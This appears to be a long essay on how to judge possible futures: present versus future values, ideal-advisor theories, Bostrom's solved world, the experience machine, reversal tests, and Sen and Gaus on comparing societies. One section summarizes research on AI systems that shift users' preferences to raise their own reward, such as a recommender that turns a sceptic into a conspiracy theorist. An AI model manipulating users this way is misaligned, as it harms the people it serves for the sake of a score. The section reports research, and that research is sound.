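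The economist John Harsanyi suggested using empathy, by asking whether we would rather be one person in her situation or another in his. Pettigrew doubts that he could do this reliably even for himself as a parent, and it would be much harder for people with redesigned minds. Another idea is to look for things that both selves value equally. Becoming a police officer presumably won't change how much Aneri likes chocolate ice cream or lemon sorbet, so perhaps these could line up her two scales. Pettigrew objects that a full description of any outcome also includes how much conformity her life contains, which she will value differently once she joins the police. He thinks a related method, which matches intervals between outcomes, can succeed. It may well work for Aneri, who would keep most of her tastes, but the people in B may have kept too few of theirs for us to match anything.

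We would also have to choose *p*. If we weight everyone equally, which sounds fair, and B will contain a thousand people for each person alive now, *p* is about 0.001, and we are back to letting the inhabitants decide. Pettigrew also concedes that his rule can give different results depending on how finely we describe the outcomes, and replies that one level of description must be the right one. A weighted mix is probably most useful for testing whether the same future keeps winning as we vary both the weight and the scale. Neither A nor B does, but a future that both present people and its own inhabitants thought dreadful would lose at every weight.

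### What we would want if we knew better

Some changes in what people want are plainly improvements, because they result from learning something. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. If Lonnie knew everything about his body and situation, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. On Railton's view, what is good for a person is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and rational. Philosophers call this an ideal-advisor theory. The advisor, in this case the fully informed Lonnie, doesn't have to want clear fluids for himself, since he isn't ill.

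In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. He suggested that the builders of a superintelligent machine have it work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wished to be. The machine would then act on those wishes where they agreed.

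Such a standard seems to combine the advantages of present and future values. It starts from us, so nobody can meet it just by giving us new tastes, and it still lets us discover that we were wrong. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that anyone could be the advisor. To compare lives, the advisor has to know what each is like from the inside, but knowing one can make it impossible to know another. A woman who has lived in every great city can't find out what village life is like for someone who has never left the village. She could forget each life before starting the next, but to compare them she would have to remember them all together, and the memories would then affect one another. Sobel also worried that an advisor who had experienced so much might see our lives as we would see our own after serious brain damage, and might advise us that we would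 be better off dead.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raised a related doubt about the advisor's authority. People differ in what they can appreciate, and a person would have to change a great deal to appreciate every life open to her. Her personality might then be so different that it would be unclear why her original self should listen to her. If the violinist's advisor now responds to music very differently from the violinist, the violinist could reasonably treat her as a well-informed stranger.

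Carlsmith's main objection is that there are many ways to idealize a person, and we may be unable to tell which is right. Suppose a novel that contains no false statements turns nearly all its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert her too. If she read it, she would say that her ideal self should have read it, but now she might call that brainwashing. Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light that compute something no human could understand. The actual Carlsmith would rather create a meadow full of happy puppies. The imagined version tells him this would be a terrible mistake, and he can't tell whether he is hearing from a wiser self or an alien.

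We could try to choose the procedure without consulting anyone's values, for instance by requiring full information. But Carlsmith points out that information alone doesn't settle a conflict between two things we want for their own sake, and the order in which someone learns things may affect which values she ends up with. We could use the procedure that the person herself prefers, but she may be torn between several, or choose one that she would later regret. Or we could use the procedure her ideal self would choose, but we can't identify her ideal self until we have picked a procedure. Almost any procedure could also end with a person who approves of it, as successful brainwashing usually does.

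The choice of procedure matters more if reasonable procedures don't all lead to the same place, and in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that they probably don't. People today agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support building a hospital. With much better technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, which the second might find worthless. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

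If there are objective moral truths, the two walkers are more likely to reach the same beliefs. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think these truths might strike most people as so strange that they would decline to act on them, or avoid learning them. If there are no such truths, reflection leaves too many choices open. Even two people who want to maximize pleasure would have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences are the most pleasant, and on what sort of brain or machine should have them. They would also have to agree on how much to trust their intuitions and how far an argument should move them from their starting views. MacAskill and Moorhouse especially doubt the popular idea that humans would agree with one another while aliens and AI systems would not. They suspect that anything powerful enough to bring all humans to exactly the same view would have to lie in the arguments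 or the experiences themselves, and would probably affect other minds as well.

The image of the walk assumes part of what the argument is meant to show, since people who set out in different directions may still meet if they are all climbing the same hill. MacAskill and Moorhouse also require a lot of agreement, because they assume that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible, so even a small remaining disagreement could lose most of the value. We need much less agreement to choose between A and B, and less still to reject a future in which everyone sits happily in a grey room. Carlsmith allows for such cases. He doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that it would be a mistake.

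A practical test is therefore to idealize the same person in several ways and rely only on the preferences that all the idealized versions share. If the violinist would prefer A after reading the Stoics and then trying new pleasures, but B after doing these in the opposite order, idealizing her hasn't told us which is better. We also don't need a theory of ideal selves to correct mistakes of fact. Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot without feelings. We can tell him this without changing his values.

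### Goods for beings of a particular kind

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar gives a reason to discount the enthusiasm of people in B even if it is justified. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he defends what he calls species-relativism, the view that experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. The people in B may be right to give their world 90, but some of what they enjoy may give us no reason to join them, just as a dolphin's pleasures give the violinist no reason to become a dolphin.

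In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar adds that we care about achievements partly because they are close enough to our own for us to imagine them. We admire a woman who runs a marathon in a little over two hours, even though a bus could easily beat her. If people in B could run a marathon in ten minutes, their races might move us about as little as a bus journey does. They might find our races charming, as we find a toddler's first steps, and neither group would have missed anything that was good for it.

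Agar's view is about what is actually good for humans, so it can conflict with what present people think is good for them. Many of them might want to join B, as Davis does, and Agar could reply that most of what they would gain there is not a good for humans. This makes the view harder to check than one that relies on what people say they value. It also requires us to say which kind matters when a person belongs to several. The violinist is a human being, a mammal and a musician. If being a musician is what matters, a future with new senses and much better music might suit her very well.

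To test whether we agree with Agar about a particular change, we can imagine a child who will grow up with the mind and tastes of people in B, and an adult who is converted to the same life. If we would congratulate the child but advise the adult to refuse, we probably think that some goods depend on the kind of being one already is. But we might just dislike drastic change, so we should also ask about small steps, such as better hearing or ten more healthy years. Few people think these would take away their humanity. It is hard to say which step in a long series would first turn a benefit into a loss, and this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the view to forbid something. It matters less for comparing A and B, which differ so much that we needn't locate the boundary between them. And if B came about over many generations, without anyone being converted, the view would give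 us little reason to think it bad for the people born there.

### When something acts on the standard

A bad standard does limited harm when we only use it to score imaginary futures. It becomes dangerous when someone tries to maximize the score, because the easiest way to raise it may be to change the people who do the scoring. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for AI systems that can influence what their users want.

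In Carroll and colleagues' model, an AI system acts in a series of steps. At each step *t*, the user is in a cognitive state *θₜ*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, *R*_θ, which scores what happens. The system's actions can change the world and the user's state, so the same event can get one score under her current reward function and another under one she might come to have. They call the situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by all the reward functions she could come to have. Somebody then has to decide which function counts.

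For example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. As he is now, Bob never wants to see them, and he gives the first one a score of −100. But once he believes in them he gives each new one 100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, showing him three in a row earns

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

It gains more the longer it continues. Recommender systems designed to maximize clicks over time work roughly this way, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

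Scoring everything with Bob's initial preferences would prevent this if he starts out as a sceptic. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he loses interest, it will draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would give every later step a score of −10.

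Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a weakness in each.

| Standard | Whose values score each step | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at that moment | Pays the system to make her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in her old values or make her later self miserable |
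| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at that moment, provided that her values develop as they would have done anyway | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | The user's at that moment, with no thought for later steps | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward clickbait |
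| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" lists coherent extrapolated volition under privileged reward. The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, permits only policies that each of the user's possible selves considers at least as good as the system doing nothing. From these, it picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another.

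These examples are deliberately simple and their numbers are invented, so they show that each failure can happen but not how often it will. They also don't establish which influences are bad. Suppose the system plays Bob difficult music, which he hates at first and then comes to love. His scores could be the same as before, but most of us would now side with the system. Carroll and colleagues draw the same lesson from retelling their examples, and conclude that the mathematics alone may not determine the right standard.

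Holding present values fixed resembles scoring by initial reward, so we should take the problem of lock-in seriously. But present values include views about change, whereas Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a change from one set of values to another. This protects someone who wants to remain open to persuasion, but only if her views about change are sensible. If Bob wants above all never to be talked out of his conspiracy theories, locking them in will score best by his present values.

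We can also apply ParetoUD to the two futures. Suppose that present people give today's world 40 points, people in A give it 20 and people in B give it 10. All three groups prefer both A and B to leaving things as they are, and since they disagree about which is better, the rule permits either. This result is useful to anyone who doubts that the future should differ from the present at all, but it depends on the scores. People in B give A only 30 points, so if they gave today's world 35, the rule would no longer permit A. ParetoUD rejects any future that is worse than today's world according to any set of values that people could come to have, including values we would be horrified to see them acquire.

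Later work mostly asks how a person's values came to change, rather than which moment in her life to choose. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which preferences an AI system should follow when people's moral judgments shift over time. It suggests that a change should count if it came from deliberating over all the available information, that we may want to ignore other changes, and that we can't tell the two kinds apart without knowing what caused them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about satisfied preferences, which look the same whether a system has respected people's choices or shaped what they want. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, would instead judge systems by whether they give people and communities a lasting ability to flourish. That would stop a system from scoring well merely by satisfying wants it had created, but somebody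 would still have to say what flourishing consists of.

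## Building an answer one value at a time

Describing flourishing all at once is hard, so Bostrom starts with an empty life and adds one good at a time. He goes through the additions in his Clearer Thinking interview, and The Independent reports that his book presents "five rings of defence" against futility. A reader who thinks the first good is not enough can add the next and see whether the life now sounds worth having. Bostrom leaves the end of disease, poverty and other evils off the list, though he thinks ending them might alone be reason enough to want a solved world.

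If we hold present values fixed, the list should include only goods that people already care about and could still have if nobody needed their help.

### From pleasure to golf

Bostrom begins with pleasure. Nearly everyone cares about feeling good, and enjoyment depends on the state of the brain, so people could still have it after every problem was solved. Bostrom calls raw pleasure intellectually uninteresting but says it might be the most important value of all. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses it to set a lower limit on how badly things could go, since people in a solved world who can think of nothing else to do can at least live in safe and perfect bliss. That needn't resemble life in a drug den. Someone could walk through the woods at sunrise with the joy she felt when her first child was born. But the people in the grey room also have plenty of pleasure, and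 they seem to lack anything worth being pleased about.

Bostrom therefore adds "experience texture", the content of an experience as opposed to how pleasant it is. People already enjoy looking at beautiful things, understanding how something works and admiring a kind act. None of this depends on being useful. A student gains something from seeing why there are infinitely many prime numbers, even though Euclid proved it more than two thousand years ago.

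Over a very long life, she might run out of things to appreciate. According to Alexander, Bostrom is unsure whether the supply of possible art is limited, and suggests that people could adjust their interests to notice ever finer differences. By present values this is a doubtful gain, because it is close to altering people to enjoy the grey room. Bostrom's better answer is that some pleasures don't depend on novelty. He thinks the 162,330th cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one they drank a century earlier.

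A life of contemplation and tea would still be passive, and most people also like doing things. Singing in a choir or walking with a friend can be worth doing for its own sake, even if a machine sings better. But such activities may not give people something to aim for. A violinist enjoys playing, and she also wants to master pieces that are too hard for her.

Bostrom's solution is artificial purpose. People can set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a golf club, so carrying it there by hand would be quicker but wouldn't achieve her goal. Similarly, the violinist can aim to learn a concerto by practising. A machine could install the concerto overnight, but that wouldn't achieve her goal. Artificial purpose serves the value that people place on effort and skill, including the chance that they will fail.

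Alexander doubts that sport would survive as easily as Bostrom thinks. He imagines a computer that can work out from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she will lift in a year's time. The few people with the best genes would compete to follow the ideal programme most exactly, and one of them would lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest would win. These are serious problems for contests that people watch for the suspense. They matter much less to an amateur who wants to become stronger through her own efforts and already knows she will never win. She can also agree with her friends not to consult the computer, as crossword solvers agree not to look up the answers.

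Some climbers might feel that climbing Everest doesn't count unless they could die doing it. For them, Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the protections of utopia don't apply. Alexander likes this idea best, but asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse and shouts that she has changed her mind. People would have to decide whether to allow zones where nobody would come to rescue her. He notes that political questions like this one would remain however rich everyone became, and might give people something meaningful to do.

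Artificial purpose still leaves out being needed. If the golfer misses her putt, nobody else is any worse off.

### Purposes that other people create

Suppose Anna wants her brother Ben to be happy, and Ben wants her to write a speech for his wedding. A machine could write a better one, but Ben wants his sister to have thought about what to say. Anna now has a purpose that she didn't invent and that no machine can take over. Bostrom thinks such purposes are common. Some traditions, for example, continue only if people perform the rituals themselves instead of sending robots. Alexander adds that a robot can't fast on Yom Kippur for us, and that if a grandmother hoped her descendants would remember her, only they can fulfill that hope.

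These ties serve people's wish to matter to one another. They survive in a solved world because people want some things to come from a particular person, and they last only as long as people still want this. Bostrom suspects that AI companions could become better company than most humans, and wonders whether many of us dislike the idea only because of when we grew up. If our descendants came to prefer AI companions, they might not miss each other, but the loss of these ties could still be great by present values.

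Alexander finds some of these purposes gimmicky. Suppose someone pledges to be sad unless her friend climbs Everest, and alters her own brain to make sure of it. The friend can now save her from sadness by making the climb, so she has given the friend a purpose. Some people will see this as cheating, and Alexander points out that a lot depends on how we define the word.

If we hold present values fixed, we can say that a solution cheats someone when it gives her the feeling of having something she values without the thing itself. Golf doesn't cheat a person who values effort, because the effort is real. The pledge cheats a person who values relieving suffering that she didn't bring about. She is like a firefighter whose friends start fires for him to put out. Ben's request doesn't cheat Anna if he really wants her speech, but it does if he asks only to keep her busy, like a father who lets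 his small child "help" with the cooking.

So whether a solution is a cheat can depend on the person, and some people may find nothing on the list satisfying. Alexander concedes that the book probably has nothing to offer someone who insists on making a large and original difference to the lives of many living people. But he adds that most of us don't make such a difference now, and we don't usually conclude that our lives are worthless.

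### Quieter values

Bostrom also thinks we may be overlooking some values. He suggests that urgent needs hide subtler reasons for acting, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, just as the sun hides the stars during the day. He thinks it would be appropriate to give these reasons more weight if nobody were hungry or in danger.

This could mean either that a value gains weight or that it guides more of what a person does. Suppose a woman now gives 90 points to preventing suffering and 3 points to keeping up her family's customs. Today she rightly ignores the customs whenever they get in the way of helping someone. In a solved world there is no suffering left to prevent, so the customs may decide how she spends her afternoon. They would then make up a much larger share of her reasons for acting, even if she still gave them 3 points.

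Bostrom seems to want more than that, because he says people should become attuned to the quieter values, as our pupils widen at night. If she came to give the customs 30 points, her values would have changed. Someone scoring the future by present values can count the extra 27 points only if present people would want their values to change in that way. They may well want this, but we would need the same kind of evidence we asked for before giving Future B its points for free growth.

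### Would you plug in?

Someone with very strict standards might want to face real danger without knowing that a machine could rescue her. Alexander suggests that she could live as Napoleon for a while in a simulation, with her memories of utopia erased. Many people would consider this the worst cheat of all, and philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether they are right.

In *The Experience Machine* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a tank that would give people any experiences they chose. Inside, they would think it was all really happening. Others could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay out to look after them. Nozick expected people to refuse, and his first explanation was that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. If he was right, their refusal would be evidence for everything on Bostrom's list after pleasure and texture.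 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* notes that one researcher easily found 28 scholars who thought the example refuted hedonism.

That researcher was Dan Weijers, who also put the question to people who weren't professional philosophers. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), he reports giving Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students of philosophy or marketing, of whom 66 (about 84%) preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored part of the scenario, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to their families, although Nozick had told readers to set such things aside.

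People might also refuse because they dislike giving up the life they have. To tell this reluctance apart from a love of reality, we can ask them to imagine that they are already in the machine. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard did so in 2010 with 72 American students. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door and explains that your whole life has been a computer program. In the rest of the man's speech, quoted in McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022), he apologizes because the machine was meant for someone else, and says you can either go back to your real life or stay and forget the conversation.

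De Brigard told a third of the students that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. Only 3 of those 24 (13%) chose reality. Comparing this figure with Weijers's 84%, as philosophers often do, is misleading because a person can value reality a great deal and still not want to go to prison. The other two groups provide better evidence. De Brigard told one that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco and gave the other no details, and in both groups about half chose to stay in the machine. When he told further students that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay. If people mainly wanted to live in reality, far more of them should have left. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon a familiar life, whether or not it is real.

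Weijers tried to remove the influence of the familiar in stages. He first wrote a version of Nozick's scenario with fewer distractions, which raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking students what a stranger should do, rather than what they themselves should do, added another 12 points. Finally, he told them that the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine and enjoyed most of his best experiences there. This added 12 more points, and 55% thought the stranger should plug in for good.

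But a reluctance to leave a familiar life isn't necessarily a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that anyone who unplugs in De Brigard's story loses everyone she knows. He also questioned whether survey respondents can imagine really facing this choice. In his slides *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers reports following up the point about relationships. He asked 140 American adults, recruited online, whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine, and 42% said yes. He then told a separate group of 101 that all their friends and relatives had already plugged into their own machines and would never be in contact again, and 68% of this group said yes.

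Much of what looks like a love of reality seems to be a love of the people in it. This is good news for a solved world, which need not take anyone's friends away. But 32% still refused when everyone they loved had gone, so some people apparently value reality for other reasons. We would need more detailed cases to identify those reasons. Carlsmith points out on his blog Hands and Cities that most versions of the story don't specify whether there are other conscious people in the simulation or how mistaken you are about the world outside. A simulation that a whole town enters together, knowing what it is, might be much less objectionable. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, draws a comparison with virtual worlds such as Second Life, whose users know where they are and still find meaning there.

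Few people think pleasure alone is enough for a good future. When the philosopher K. Inglis asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being was plugged into a machine that produced constant bliss and no other experiences, only 5.3% called it a good future that we should try to achieve. Some students may have imagined that it would be boring, although the description rules that out. Even so, Bostrom has good reason to keep adding values to his list.

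### Testing one value at a time

These experiments suggest ways for the violinist to check whether she really values practising. She can imagine that a machine installed her skill when she was a child, and ask whether she would have it removed so that she could learn to play from the beginning. She can ask what she would advise a stranger to do. She should also imagine that her teacher and the rest of her quartet will stay in her life whatever she chooses, in case she values practice mainly for the company.

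Her choice must also involve giving something up. In one study of the experience machine, more than 90% of people said that a stranger should choose a real life over a simulated one that felt exactly as good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly discounts this result, partly because participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. Choosing reality also meant giving up no pleasure, so anyone who thought reality might have even a little value should have chosen it. The violinist learns more if she asks how many other pleasures she would give up to keep practising. If her answer varies a lot between versions of the question, she can keep practice on her list but should give it a wide range of scores.

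She should be careful about asking only what a stranger should do, because she may overlook the value of things that matter to her in particular, such as this quartet and these friends. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) discuss an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a bar of chocolate and then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord allow that some students may have become fond of their mugs, which need not be irrational. They reserve the term "status quo bias" for an inappropriate preference for something because it is how things already are.

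They find a clearer case among Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable power than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of those with reliable power chose to keep it, and only about 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with unreliable power, 58% chose to keep their service, and about 6% chose the other group's. It is hard to believe that so many people happened to start with the service that suited them best.

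### How much struggle is enough?

Bostrom and Ord developed the reversal test to find status quo bias in arguments about enhancing human intelligence. When someone says that increasing a quantity would make things worse, we ask her whether reducing it would make things better. If she says no, she is claiming that the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. This could be true, but it isn't true of most possible amounts, so she needs to explain why it is true of the present one. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

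We can apply the test to the common complaint that life without struggle would be empty. Suppose a woman spends forty hours a week on things she has to do, including her job, housework and tax forms, and thinks her life would be worse with thirty. Would fifty be better? If she says yes, she has passed the test, though we might ask why she uses a washing machine to save time. If she says no, she has to explain why forty hours is the right amount, when it depends mostly on her employer and on which household appliances people have invented.

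Bostrom and Ord consider several ways to give such an explanation. One is that evolution has already found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. Humans did evolve under hardship and may need some of it. But our ancestors didn't do office work or fill in tax forms, so their history gives us no particular reason to settle on forty hours. Another is that the change itself does harm, since people who have worked all their lives may feel lost when they stop. This is a good reason to go slowly, but the harm falls mainly on one generation, and those who grow up with more free time could enjoy it from the start.

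She could also argue that the risk is too great, since a society that gave up necessary work might lose something it could not get back. Bostrom and Ord reply to such arguments that uncertainty includes the chance of unexpected benefits, so she would have to show that the likely losses are larger. They take a similar approach to the worry that someone who changes enough might become a different person. Children change enormously as they grow up, and we don't usually think this is bad for them.

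Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test accounts for all these considerations at once. In their example, a poison in the water supply reduces everyone's intelligence, and doctors offset the damage with a permanent treatment. When the poison later disappears, people become more intelligent than they were originally, and it would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. We can apply the same test to struggle. Suppose a crop disease adds ten hours of farm work to everyone's forty-hour week, and engineers build machines that save ten hours. Years later the disease dies out, and people can look forward to a thirty-hour week. Hardly anyone would want to smash the machines, and those who wouldn't have a strong reason to think the machines would have been worth building even without the disease.

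But a solved world removes all forty hours. In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain the best amount. Suppose the best amount for this woman is twenty-five hours. She would gain by going from forty to thirty, but could still be worse off with none than she is today. To look for the point where further cuts would make her worse off, we could repeat the story of the crop disease, removing ten more hours each time, and ask her when she would start smashing machines. She might readily give up the paperwork but refuse to give up the last few hours of looking after her father.

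Her answer would also help identify what she values. The solved world removes only the struggles that people can't avoid, and she could replace them with twenty-five hours of golf or violin practice. If that would satisfy her, she values effort, which artificial purpose can provide. If not, she probably values being needed, and has to hope that other people will go on wanting things that only she can do.

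### Adding up the list

Even someone who accepts every item on Bostrom's list may not know whether she should want a solved world, because, as Hammerton complained, Bostrom gives no way to weigh rich experience against lost meaning. We can see how much this matters by making up some numbers. Suppose that life in a solved world would contain 60 more points of pleasure and beauty than life today, and 20 fewer points of meaning. If a point of meaning is worth *w* points of pleasure, the overall change is

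60 − 20*w*,

which is positive only if *w* is less than 3. The violinist, who sets *w* at 2, gains 20 points. A nurse who sets it at 5 loses 40. They agree about what the solved world contains and about which things are good, and still reach opposite conclusions.

Bostrom could reply that the loss of meaning is smaller than it looks. Hammerton describes Bostrom's own theory of meaning, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", on which a person's life can be meaningful because she loves and appreciates what is good, even if she produces none of it. If that reduced the loss from 20 points to 5, the nurse would gain 35. But Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his theory against its rivals, and a nurse who finds meaning in making sick people better has little reason to adopt it just because it gives a more cheerful result.

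We may not need very precise weights to reach a verdict. With these numbers, the nurse only has to decide whether a point of meaning is worth more or less to her than three points of pleasure, and many people could answer that with some confidence. The 60 and the 20 are harder to estimate. People who want only a moderate amount of happiness, as many did in the surveys of ideal lives, would not count all the extra pleasure as a gain, so the 60 would be too high for them. The 20 depends on how many purposes other people would continue to provide. Even so, present people would find something to care about in a solved world, since they already care about music, hard games and their brothers' weddings.

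## Comparing futures without describing the best one

The nurse could reject a solved world without knowing which world would suit her best, because she only had to compare it with the world she lives in. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks people can settle questions of justice in much the same way, and his argument applies to futures too.

### Mountains and paintings

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen criticized philosophers who, like John Rawls, begin by describing a perfectly just society. According to the political theorist Valentini, he claims that knowing what such a society would look like is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two imperfect ones. It isn't necessary because we can find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley by measuring them both, and knowing that Everest is higher than either doesn't help. Sen uses paintings to show that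 it isn't sufficient. As openDemocracy explains, someone may be sure that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world, but we can't infer from this how she would rank a Picasso against a Van Gogh.

An option that is more like the best one isn't always better, so we can't reliably rank the other two pictures by how closely they resemble the *Mona Lisa*. A man whose favourite drink is strong black coffee may prefer plain water to weak coffee, even though weak coffee is more like his favourite.

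If Sen is right, we could score Future A at 80 and Future B at 50 without knowing whether some other future would score 200. That would help, because the best futures may depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

A review on La Vie des idées suggests a reply. Mountains are easy to compare because everyone agrees to compare their height, whereas choosing the measure is a large part of the work in a theory of justice. This is true, but it shows only that we need a standard of judgment, which we can have without knowing what the best future looks like. We do need to know roughly how much present people care about health, company and freedom, and where we don't know this, some comparisons will have no clear result. Others will still be easy, since almost anyone would consider a world just like ours but without malaria to be better.

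Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) argues that comparisons need an ideal after all. Its examples include a society that could become more just in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for later ones. We do have to look beyond the next step to judge this, but we have been scoring whole histories, so a future's score already includes both the sacrifice and the later gains. We need to know how good the destination is, but we don't need to know whether a better one exists. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, similarly argues that if a theory let us place the alternatives along a line from less just to more just, we could pursue greater justice, and even greater "expected justice", without ever calling a society just or unjust.

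People alive now might also be the generation that makes the sacrifices. A detour that brings benefits in two hundred years is good by their values only to the extent that they care about the people who will enjoy those benefits.

### When improvements interact

The philosopher Gerald Gaus accepted that we can compare societies similar to our own without an ideal. But in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), he argued that a society that always takes the next available improvement may move away from the best arrangement it could reach and get stuck with a worse one.

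Replying to critics of the book, Gaus (2018) illustrates this with four tasks: supplying public goods, distributing private goods, setting incomes and allocating jobs. A society can give each task to a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible arrangements. Suppose that a bureaucracy now supplies public goods, markets do everything else, and a certain kind of socialist scores the result at 50. Her ideal, which she scores at 100, keeps the market for private goods and decides the rest by vote. If the society starts voting only on public goods, it becomes more like her ideal, but rich people might then buy influence over the vote, and the score would fall to 40. If a bureaucracy takes over incomes instead, the score rises to 60, but the society becomes less like her ideal. Gaus calls this dilemma between improving the society now and moving it closer to the ideal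 "The Choice".

It arises because the value of each arrangement depends on the others. Gaus borrows a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which an organism has *N* genes and each gene's contribution to fitness depends on *K* others. If *K* is 0, the effects add up, and anyone who keeps making single improvements will reach the best combination. If *K* is *N* − 1, changing one gene can change fitness unpredictably. For values in between, there are usually several peaks, which are combinations that no single change can improve, and someone who accepts only improvements can get stuck on a low one.

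Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, complains that this debate focuses too much on the image of a mountain range. Gaus answers that his peaks are no more metaphorical than the "players" in game theory, since the mathematics defines both. He is right about the model, but we still have to ask whether the things present people care about interact as the model assumes. Gaus cites Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found in their fieldwork on institutions that changing one rule can alter how the others work. We can easily think of similar cases in a single life.

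Suppose that a woman can have machines that do her job and her housework, a treatment that prevents boredom, and AI companions who are always patient with her. By her present values, each would improve her life by 10 points if she had it alone. Any two overlap, which costs 8 points. For example, the machines take away most of what bored her, so the treatment then does less for her. If she has all three, she loses a further 20 points, because she has nothing to do, doesn't mind, and hardly ever sees another human being. Her totals are

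one change: 10

any two: 10 + 10 − 8 = 12

all three: 30 − (3 × 8) − 20 = −14.

If she considers each change separately, she will want all three and expect to gain 30 points, but she will end up 14 points worse off than she is today. Even if she had tried every pair, she would expect to gain 6 points from the whole set, because the last 20-point loss occurs only when all three changes are combined.

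Bostrom remarks that single improvements appeal to people even when their sum may not. Someone who would gladly accept less illness, less drudgery and better moods might dislike the solved world they lead to. She could be right about both the individual improvements and their sum, so her dislike isn't necessarily a sign of status quo bias, even though she approved of every step.

The woman's case doesn't count against comparing worlds in Sen's way. If she scores her whole life again after each change, she gains 10 points, then 2, and then sees that the third change would lower her score by 26. She stops after two changes, which happens to be the best she can do. She goes wrong only if she scores each change separately and adds up the scores, as we might do with a survey that asked about each technology on its own. But scoring every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten possible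 changes make 1,024 combinations. We would have to concentrate on the changes that people are likely to adopt together.

Gaus is more worried about the opposite case, in which changes are bad separately and good together. A life of a thousand years might be tedious without some way to renew one's interests, and a treatment that renewed them might be unsettling in a life of eighty years. If each change alone makes life 10 points worse but the two together make it 50 points better, a person who accepts only immediate improvements will never reach that improvement. The Niskanen Center says we can either "just go up" or bet that later benefits will make up for definite losses now. Whether to take the bet depends on how well we can judge the distant world.

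### How far to trust a distant estimate

Gaus thinks we are bad at judging societies very different from our own. Social scientists have studied societies like ours, in which markets set most incomes, but can say little about one that combined markets, votes and bureaucracies in an unfamiliar way. He asks how the socialist in his example can be so sure about her ideal when she knows so little about the arrangements halfway to it. Once she reached one of these, he says, she would almost certainly revise her opinion of the ideal.

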